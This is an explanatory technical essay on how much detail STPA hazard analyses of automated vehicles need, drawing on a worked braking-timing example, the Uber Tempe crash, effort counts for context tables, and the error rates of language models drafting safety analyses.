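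However, the radar hasn't reported the lorry, and the fusion module doesn't accept an object from the camera alone until it appears in three lists in a row. A new list arrives every 0.1 seconds. The camera team stops measuring at the first list, and the fusion team measures its 0.2 seconds from the third. The planner starts a new calculation every 0.2 seconds, and its team measures from the start of the calculation. If the lorry enters the environment model just after a calculation has begun, the planner doesn't take it into account until the next one.

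| What happens | Whose limit covers it | Seconds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera module lists the lorry | Camera | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two more lists arrive | None | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The fusion module adds the lorry to the environment model | Fusion | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The planner's next calculation begins | None | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| The planner provides a braking trajectory | Planner | 0.2 | 1.3 |
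| The motion controller and brakes respond | Motion controller and brakes | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In 1.6 seconds the car travels 49 metres, which leaves 71 metres for braking. It needs 78, so it hits the lorry at about 32 km/h.

An analysis of the camera module alone would find nothing wrong. The fusion team would see the three-list rule in its drawing, but the rule looks like a sensible way to avoid braking for a reflection. Only someone who knows the car's total time limit can tell that the rule is dangerous.

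At vehicle level, analysts would record that the ADS provides the brake command too late when a stationary vehicle is in the lane. They could derive the 1.4-second limit from this and test the car against it. A test with a dummy lorry might reveal the problem, provided the planner's timing was unfavourable on that run, but it wouldn't show where the delay arose.

The system-level drawing is the best place to look because it contains the whole path from the camera to the brakes, so the team can ask in step four why the planner's model of the road is out of date. But a control structure doesn't show when each clock starts. If the analysts only copy the four limits onto the arrows, they will get 1.2 seconds and miss any delay before the clocks start, so they also have to ask the fusion and planning teams about that delay. The fusion team can answer "up to 0.2 seconds" without explaining its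 software, so the analysts don't need a drawing of the module's internals.

Once the carmaker knows the waiting times, it can work backwards from the requirement for the whole system to the requirement for one module. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) formally derives what a trajectory prediction module must guarantee from the contract for the whole system and the contract for the planner and controller. In the example, everything except the camera takes 1.1 seconds, so the camera module has just under 0.3 seconds, not 0.5. If the supplier can't achieve this, the carmaker has to shorten one of the waits or lower the car's speed.

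### What the Tempe crash shows

The Uber crash that Kölln cites in support of vehicle-level analysis happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the causes in much more detail than Kölln does. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so the crash is a useful case for studying how accidents happen without a failure.

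The investigators didn't sort the causes by abstraction level, but most of them fit one fairly well:

| Cause | Coarsest drawing that would show it |
| --- | --- |
| The ADS discarded the woman's earlier positions when it reclassified her | System level, with perception and path prediction as separate boxes |
| The ADS delayed braking and relied on the operator | Vehicle level, with the operator |
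| Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off | System level, with Volvo's braking system as a second controller |
| The operator was not watching the road | Vehicle level, with the operator |
| Uber supervised its operators poorly | Vehicle level, with a boundary that includes the company |

The ADS kept changing its classification of the woman, as Kölln describes. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane.

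An engineer reviewing only path prediction might accept this rule, because a bicycle moves differently from a car. Someone reviewing only perception might accept some switching between classifications, because the ADS never lost track of the object. Together, the rule and the switching kept the ADS from recognizing that a person was walking into the car's path. In terms of contracts, path prediction needed a stable classification that perception didn't guarantee.

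The ADS also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. This gap was inside path prediction, so a separate analysis of that module could have found it. Uber already trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks.

The ADS recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because of false alarms. After that second, the ADS was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision with a deceleration of at most 7 m/s². It couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

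The NTSB accepts that a short suppression may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. Its safety depended on the operator, who doesn't appear in a diagram of the planner. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

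Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier. Supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car videos, and the company had no safety division. An analysis of only the car and its operator could show that she might look away, but it could not explain why nobody at Uber noticed.

The clearest conflict between modules was between the ADS and the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Neither problem exists in a car with only one of the two systems.

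Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule, which allowed both systems to run together.

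The Tempe crash is strong evidence for analysing more than one module at a time, since most of its five causes involve a relationship between two components. An analyst can describe all five without diagramming the inside of a sensor.

The crash is weaker evidence that separate analyses overlook such relationships. Uber and Volvo knew their systems were incompatible. They erred by switching one off without fully replacing what it did. The NTSB also found Uber's risk assessment procedures inadequate, so the crash doesn't show what careful separate analyses with written contracts would have missed.

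A repair inside the ADS alone might have prevented the crash. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the ADS classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and braked in time. This was the company's own simulation, but it illustrates why sorting causes by level doesn't determine where engineers should fix them.

### Joining separate analyses

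Some methods are designed to find conflicts between controllers. *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015) extends STPA to find combinations of commands that are unsafe together. It examines driver assistance functions such as Auto Hold, which keeps a stopped car's brakes on, Engine Idle Stop, which switches the engine off at a standstill, and adaptive cruise control. These functions could conflict if, for example, cruise control tries to follow the car ahead while Auto Hold is still holding the brakes.

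Conflicts between controllers are hard to find because commands can combine in so many ways. Ten controllers with five commands each have 1,125 pairs of commands from different controllers, without counting differences in timing. Placke and colleagues report that their method finds potential conflicts without examining every combination.

An earlier thesis, Placke's *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), starts from lists of unsafe control actions, which were then identified in STPA's first step. The controllers may come from teams that never coordinated. This makes the method useful to a carmaker, which could compare lists from several suppliers without seeing their designs. In the case study, Placke found conflicts among three driver assistance systems that would have kept them from working successfully on the road.

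Applied to the Tempe car, such a method should have revealed that two controllers could send brake commands to a module with no priority rule. It would probably not have revealed the radar interference, because neither radar sends the other a command. The connection between the radars would be missing from the control structure unless someone who knew about radar frequencies added it.

Kopeikin's 2024 dissertation, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, presents a method that looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The one second of suppressed braking in Tempe was such a gap, since neither the ADS nor the operator was braking. Kopeikin applied the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft that work together, and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This suggests that analysts can miss interactions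 unless they search for them deliberately, even when the system isn't divided between companies.

In *SHARCS*, Salehi Fathabadi, Hoang and Butler use mathematical proof to keep levels of detail consistent. They combine an STPA-style analysis with Event-B, a formal language for modelling systems. They first analyse the abstract system and prove that its model keeps certain properties. They then add one component at a time, repeat the analysis, and prove that the more detailed model is still consistent with the abstract one. Finally, they collect the results in a single overview.

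The example is Tokeneer, a secure room that only authorised people may enter. The abstract model contains little more than a user who enters and leaves. Later steps add a door, a lock, an alarm, a card and a fingerprint reader. Responsibility for checking authorisation moves down from the door to the fingerprint reader, and the proofs ensure that each step preserves the original requirement.

For the highway vehicle, engineers could start with the rule that the car begins to brake within 1.4 seconds, then add the camera, fusion module and planner. If the model included all the waiting times, the proof would fail, and the engineers would know that the modules' time limits are incompatible with the 1.4-second limit. If they left out the three-list rule, the proof would succeed even though the car would still hit the lorry.

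Tokeneer is also much easier to describe than a road, because a person is either authorised or not, while a camera recognises a lorry only with some probability. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues leave the analysis of components in parallel for future work, although this is what a carmaker with many suppliers would need most. *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, by Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues at the same university, proposes building the formal models from parts and applies the approach to a mission management system for autonomous vehicles.

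People also have to agree on what passes between the modules. In the process that Schubert and colleagues used in a project with about 40 institutions, coordinators are responsible for this. They keep a shared log of the performance data that modules should exchange, such as a signal that the camera's view is impaired. Each entry needs a description, a range of possible values and a unit, and ideally an uncertainty estimate. System architects then check whether the car's hardware and software can carry the data, and document the interface.

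A log like this could prevent a misunderstanding about what "flaps extended" means or where a distance is measured from. But it isn't a hazard analysis, and the process leaves out the thresholds at which a value becomes a problem. Schubert and colleagues also acknowledge that their tool lacked formal links between requirements and interfaces, so their documentation wasn't fully traceable.

### An experiment nobody has published

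Independent teams could settle the question by analysing the same vehicle, some as a whole and some in modules. The organisers would choose a design with known weaknesses, several of them between modules, and not tell the teams what the weaknesses are. The timing problem and the Volvo's two braking systems would be good candidates.

The teams that analyze modules separately should be allowed to write contracts and check them against each other, because hardly anyone defends separate analysis without this. Both groups should get the same total number of hours. Each group would need several teams, since one experienced analyst could otherwise decide the result. The assessors who count the weaknesses shouldn't know which group a list came from.

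No published experiment appears to have compared an analysis of a whole automated vehicle with separate analyses of its parts. Kopeikin's comparison comes closest in one respect, because it covers the same system twice, but it compares a new form of STPA with an earlier analysis.

Blind tests of hazard analysis are feasible, though. Leveson and Thomas mention cases where analysts hadn't been told about an accident and only STPA found its cause. These tests compared STPA with other methods, so they can't show what STPA misses when several teams each analyse one part.

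## What extra detail finds and what it costs

Supporters of detailed control structures expect them to reveal hazards that coarse ones miss, such as a camera that adapts too slowly at a tunnel exit. But each component a team breaks into parts also adds commands and situations to check. Analysts can estimate much of this extra work in advance, because the number of checks in step three, the search for unsafe control actions, depends largely on the number of commands multiplied by the number of situations.

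### Counting the work

A command can be unsafe in four ways, so a team with C commands has at least 4 × C questions to answer. The vehicle-level drawing of the highway vehicle has three commands (accelerate, brake and steer), so it raises 12 questions. At system level there are four commands, because the planner sends a trajectory and the motion controller sends requests to the engine, brakes and steering. That raises 16 questions, so by this count the extra detail adds only four.

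Most of the work comes from the contexts. Braking is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, and analysts who list situations from memory may overlook some. They can avoid this with a context table. They choose the variables the controller needs to know about, such as the state of the lane ahead, give each variable a few values, and write one row for every combination. In each row, they ask whether the command would be dangerous in any of the four ways. The number of entries is:

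4 × C × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Each v is the number of values one variable can take. The formula applies only when all commands depend on the same variables. If they don't, the team calculates the product for each command and adds the results.

The table below applies the formula to the highway vehicle, with invented variables.

| | Vehicle level | System level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | 3 | 4 |
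| Lane ahead | Clear, moving vehicle or stationary vehicle (3) | The same three values, as reported by the camera and by the radar (3 × 3 = 9) |
| Grip | Good or poor (2) | Dry, wet or icy road, with good or worn tyres (3 × 2 = 6) |
| Vehicle close behind | Yes or no (2) | Short or long gap, closing slowly or fast (2 × 2 = 4) |
| Contexts per command | 12 | 216 |
| Entries | 4 × 3 × 12 = 144 | 4 × 4 × 216 = 3,456 |

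At one minute per entry, the vehicle-level table takes about two and a half hours and the system-level table almost 58 hours. The number of contexts grew 18-fold, while the number of commands grew by only a third. A team can therefore draw the planner and the motion controller as separate boxes with fairly little extra work, as long as it keeps the variables coarse.

Detailed contexts do reveal problems, though. If a lorry is standing in the lane and another vehicle is close behind, it is dangerous to brake hard and also dangerous not to. A table without a variable for the vehicle behind would show braking as the safe choice, so the team would miss the conflict. A team that sees the conflict can look for ways to avoid it, such as detecting stationary vehicles early enough to brake gently. The system-level table also has rows in which the camera and the radar disagree, which the vehicle-level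 table can't represent.

### What grouping can hide

Published context tables are often much smaller than this. Becker and colleagues gave each of the three commands in their SAE Level 3 highway system only two variables. Adjusting the car's position in the lane has 2 × 4 = 8 contexts, changing lanes has 4 × 2 = 8, and asking the driver to take over has 3 × 3 = 9. With six guidewords instead of the usual four types of error, these 25 contexts made 150 combinations to check.

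The study kept the numbers down partly by using one symbol for steering in both directions instead of analysing left and right separately. It also left out lane changes in which the car speeds up or slows down, because speed control was outside its scope.

Grouping left and right is reasonable for a generic system, but on a motorway a drift to one side may take the car towards faster traffic and a drift to the other towards a barrier. The lane-change table has a similar gap, because its only options for the target lane are clear or an object alongside the car, slightly ahead of it or slightly behind it. A car 80 metres back and approaching fast would probably count as "clear", although it is a familiar danger when changing lanes. Adding a two-value variable for the speed of approaching traffic would double the table from 8 contexts to 16.

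An even coarser table would have hidden one of the study's own findings. Becker and colleagues found that changing lanes too late is unsafe when there is a vehicle ahead and the target lane is clear or has a vehicle slightly ahead or behind. The finding does not cover a vehicle directly alongside. If they had described the target lane only as "clear" or "occupied", vehicles slightly ahead, slightly behind and directly alongside would all have been in the same row.

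Analysts can also shorten a table after filling it in. If a command is equally dangerous for every value of a variable, they can merge those rows and drop the variable. NHTSA did this in its 2018 lane-centring study with a standard algorithm for simplifying logical expressions. For example, failing to steer back towards the intended path can take the car out of its lane whatever other vehicle systems are requesting, so one unsafe control action could cover four contexts. The study's six commands have 50 contexts in total, which makes 300 combinations with six guidewords, and the analysts ended up with 48 unsafe control actions. Merging afterwards is safer than grouping in advance because someone has already examined every row.

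### 113 malfunctions and five hazards

NHTSA also analysed the lane-centring system with HAZOP, this time adding detail to the functions of the components. The analysts listed 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane marking, and combined each with seven guidewords, such as "loss of function" and "more than intended". They found 153 malfunctions and judged that 113 could lead to a hazard, but those 113 lead to only five vehicle-level hazards.

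One function calculates how much steering the car needs. It might give no result, or one that is too high, too low, intermittent, in the wrong direction, unnecessary or stuck at one value. At vehicle level, all seven malfunctions result in either too little steering or too much. Hawkins's University of York guidance, *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, describes this use of HAZOP as very detailed at component level but less focused on vehicle behaviour.

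The long list is still useful to the engineer who writes the steering calculation, since preventing a reversed direction requires different measures than preventing a frozen value. It is less useful for finding out how the car could hurt someone. With six commands, STPA led to the same five hazards and one more, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering. The analysts decided this was part of an existing hazard, a badly coordinated handover between driver and system. However, the two analyses belonged to one project, and the STPA started from a preliminary list of hazards based on experience and the literature, so their agreement is only weak evidence that no hazard was missed.

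STPA also produced a long list, mostly in step four. The analysts applied 26 guidewords to the components and connections in the control structure and found 1,005 causal factors, which Hawkins cites to illustrate the method's complexity. According to NHTSA, the study produced 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones, or about one for every 14 causal factors. Many of the causal factors are probably different ways of violating the same requirement.

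Readers can't use totals like these to rank studies. NHTSA notes that the number of malfunctions depends on how analysts define the system, interpret the guidewords and use their judgement. The totals from Kölln and Continental, for example, come from different vehicles, teams and definitions. A high total may mean that the team was thorough or only that it didn't merge rows.

Hours spent, agreement between analysts and hazards missed would be better measures, but few studies report them. Kölln recorded working time for only one level of detail, Nouri and colleagues estimated effort by counting boxes, and Cabosky's study of three levels had only one analyst. No published study appears to have compared the time taken and hazards missed by several teams analysing the same automated vehicle at different abstraction levels.

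### A template for loss scenarios

Hawkins considers the search for causes the most challenging part of STPA, because it relies heavily on engineers' knowledge and has no systematic method. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes one. Analysts write an abstract scenario for each of the four classes of loss scenario, using fixed wording. If the ADS does not provide the brake command when a stationary vehicle is in the lane ahead, the four scenarios are:

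- The ADS does not provide the brake command, although its inputs correctly show the stationary vehicle.
- The inputs to the ADS do not adequately show the stationary vehicle.
- The ADS provides the brake command, but the brakes do not receive it.
- The brakes receive the command, but the car does not slow down.

Analysts can write these sentences without knowing what is inside the ADS. Because the wording is fixed, software could also generate them from the unsafe control actions. The 48 unsafe control actions in NHTSA's study would give 192 abstract scenarios, a much shorter list to review than 1,005 causal factors.

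The analysts then look for a solution to each scenario, and add detail only if they haven't found one. In the second scenario, they might require that the radar can trigger braking by itself. If this solves the problem, they don't need to analyze the inside of the camera module.

This rule, like any rule for when to stop adding detail, can lead a team to stop too early. Suppose the radar's software ignores stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges. The radar then can't make up for a camera that misses a stationary object, but the team will discover this only if it looks inside the radar module or asks the supplier.

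Thomas describes two ways to refine a scenario. Analysts can ask the engineers who know the controller why it would make the decision in the scenario. This took less than 15 minutes in one real project. For more rigour, they can work through a general model of a controller, which includes its responsibilities, algorithm, process model, operating mode and how it interprets inputs.

Thomas lists 14 applications of the method between 2016 and 2024, including driver assistance software at Qualcomm, and reports that every one revealed important scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. This is encouraging, but a second look at almost any system will find something new, and Thomas took part in several of the projects. Thomas also acknowledges that the method takes longer to teach. It is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out, although some projects needed less time.

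### Ranking unsafe control actions

A team with a long list of unsafe control actions can rank them before writing loss scenarios in step four. In *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked 318 unsafe control actions for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft and gave 110 of them high priority. A team could begin step four with those 110, about a third of the list.

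Each unsafe control action receives a severity from 1 to 20, based on the worst loss it could cause. The analysts combine this with an impact factor for the controller that gives the command. Experts separately score how critical the action is, how easily someone could control its effects, and how easily someone could detect it. A simulation then varies the scores at random to show how much the ranking depends on them.

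The severity scale reflects the priorities of the companies and authorities that took part. A complete loss of customer satisfaction scores 16, while minor injuries score 10. A carmaker using this scale for safety decisions would have to keep commercial losses separate.

Severity is also unlikely to help much with ranking inside a module. STPA assumes worst-case conditions, so a late exposure command and a missing brake command can both end in a fatal crash and would receive similar severity scores. The ranking would then depend mainly on the impact factor and the experts' judgment. The simulation can show whether small disagreements between experts matter, but it can't correct a mistake they all make.

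El Badaoui and colleagues still regard every unsafe control action as relevant, so the ranking changes the order of the work more than the amount. They also note that the number of results depends on how detailed the analysis is. A team that splits one unsafe control action into ten could therefore fill the top of the ranking with variations of one problem.

### An audit of a failed project

A poorly trained team can waste far more time than it would save by choosing a less detailed diagram. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing the expected results. They scored the project on 70 items based on SAE's J3307 standard, rating each from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

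| Score | Number of items |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The engineers were talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but they skipped most of the required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal STPA training and a plan for carrying out and reviewing the work. They note in the team's defence that SAE published J3307 only in March 2025, so the engineers probably couldn't have followed it from the beginning.

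For comparison, Thomas and Young describe how the US Air Force trained a team, gave it a facilitator and applied STPA in one to two weeks before a flight test of an AI-flown aircraft. Thomas helped develop STPA and Young works as a consultant, so both have an interest in recommending training and facilitators. Still, a strict auditor alone would not easily explain 57 zeros.

The audit covers one project, which did not involve a vehicle, and its results don't show whether the team's drawing was too coarse or too detailed. But it suggests a problem with comparing abstraction levels across published studies. If one team had a good facilitator and the other had none, the difference in their results may have little to do with the detail in their drawings.

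### Drafts from language models

Large language models could greatly reduce the work of detailed analysis, because they can fill in thousands of table entries. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that, in a study of software that uses machine learning, they were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command could be unsafe. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, written by members of a solar car racing team in Toronto, also reports high accuracy and less work for engineers.

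The most detailed error rates for cars come from a study of HARA, the ISO 26262 procedure for rating hazards. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on cases drawn from 3,000 that certified safety engineers had analysed in industrial projects. All the cases involve the same malfunction, unrequested drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. The models had to describe what could happen, then rate the risk.

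The models were very good at identifying who was in danger but much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to a dangerous event in the given situation, where the best model scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the ASIL, the best result was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common ratings equal weight. Two engineers who independently reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations, but they were checking existing answers, which is easier than writing them from scratch.

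The most dangerous mistake is to rate a hazard so low that ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures. After seeing three examples, the models did this in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. The rate rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models often left out important details of the situation and misjudged how easily people could avoid harm.

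These rates apply to HARA and to models such as GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better. But the weakness matters for STPA too, because a command is unsafe only in a particular context. A model that leaves out the vehicle close behind will make the same mistake in a context table as in a HARA.

### Who checks the draft

Suppose a language model fills in the highway vehicle's system-level table in a few minutes. If 1,000 of the 3,456 entries are dangerous and the model marks 15% of those as safe, which is close to the lower error rate in the HARA study, then about 2,600 entries will be marked safe and 150 of them will be wrong. An engineer who checks only the entries marked dangerous won't see any of these errors. Checking the whole table at one minute per entry would take 58 hours, as long as filling it in by hand.

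The engineer could check all 144 entries of the vehicle-level table in an afternoon. Faster drafting removes one reason to choose a coarse table, which is the time a detailed one takes to write, but it moves much of the work to review.

The software that runs the language model needs checking as well. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies several hazards that don't depend on the quality of the model's answers. For example, the tool might email a report that still contains unresolved errors, or fail to log a request to the model. Someone could also tamper with the system description and so steer the analysis. A missing log entry could prevent a carmaker from tracing a camera requirement back to the hazard it came from.

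A more promising use of language models is to look for components that may need more detailed analysis. The team could do the vehicle-level analysis itself, have a model draft a detailed analysis of the camera module, which the team has treated as a single unit, and check the draft only for requirements missing from the team's own analysis. If the draft includes a time limit for exposure control at tunnel exits, a camera engineer can assess it quickly. If the draft misses the problem, the team is no worse off, unless it takes the draft as proof that the module needs no further analysis.
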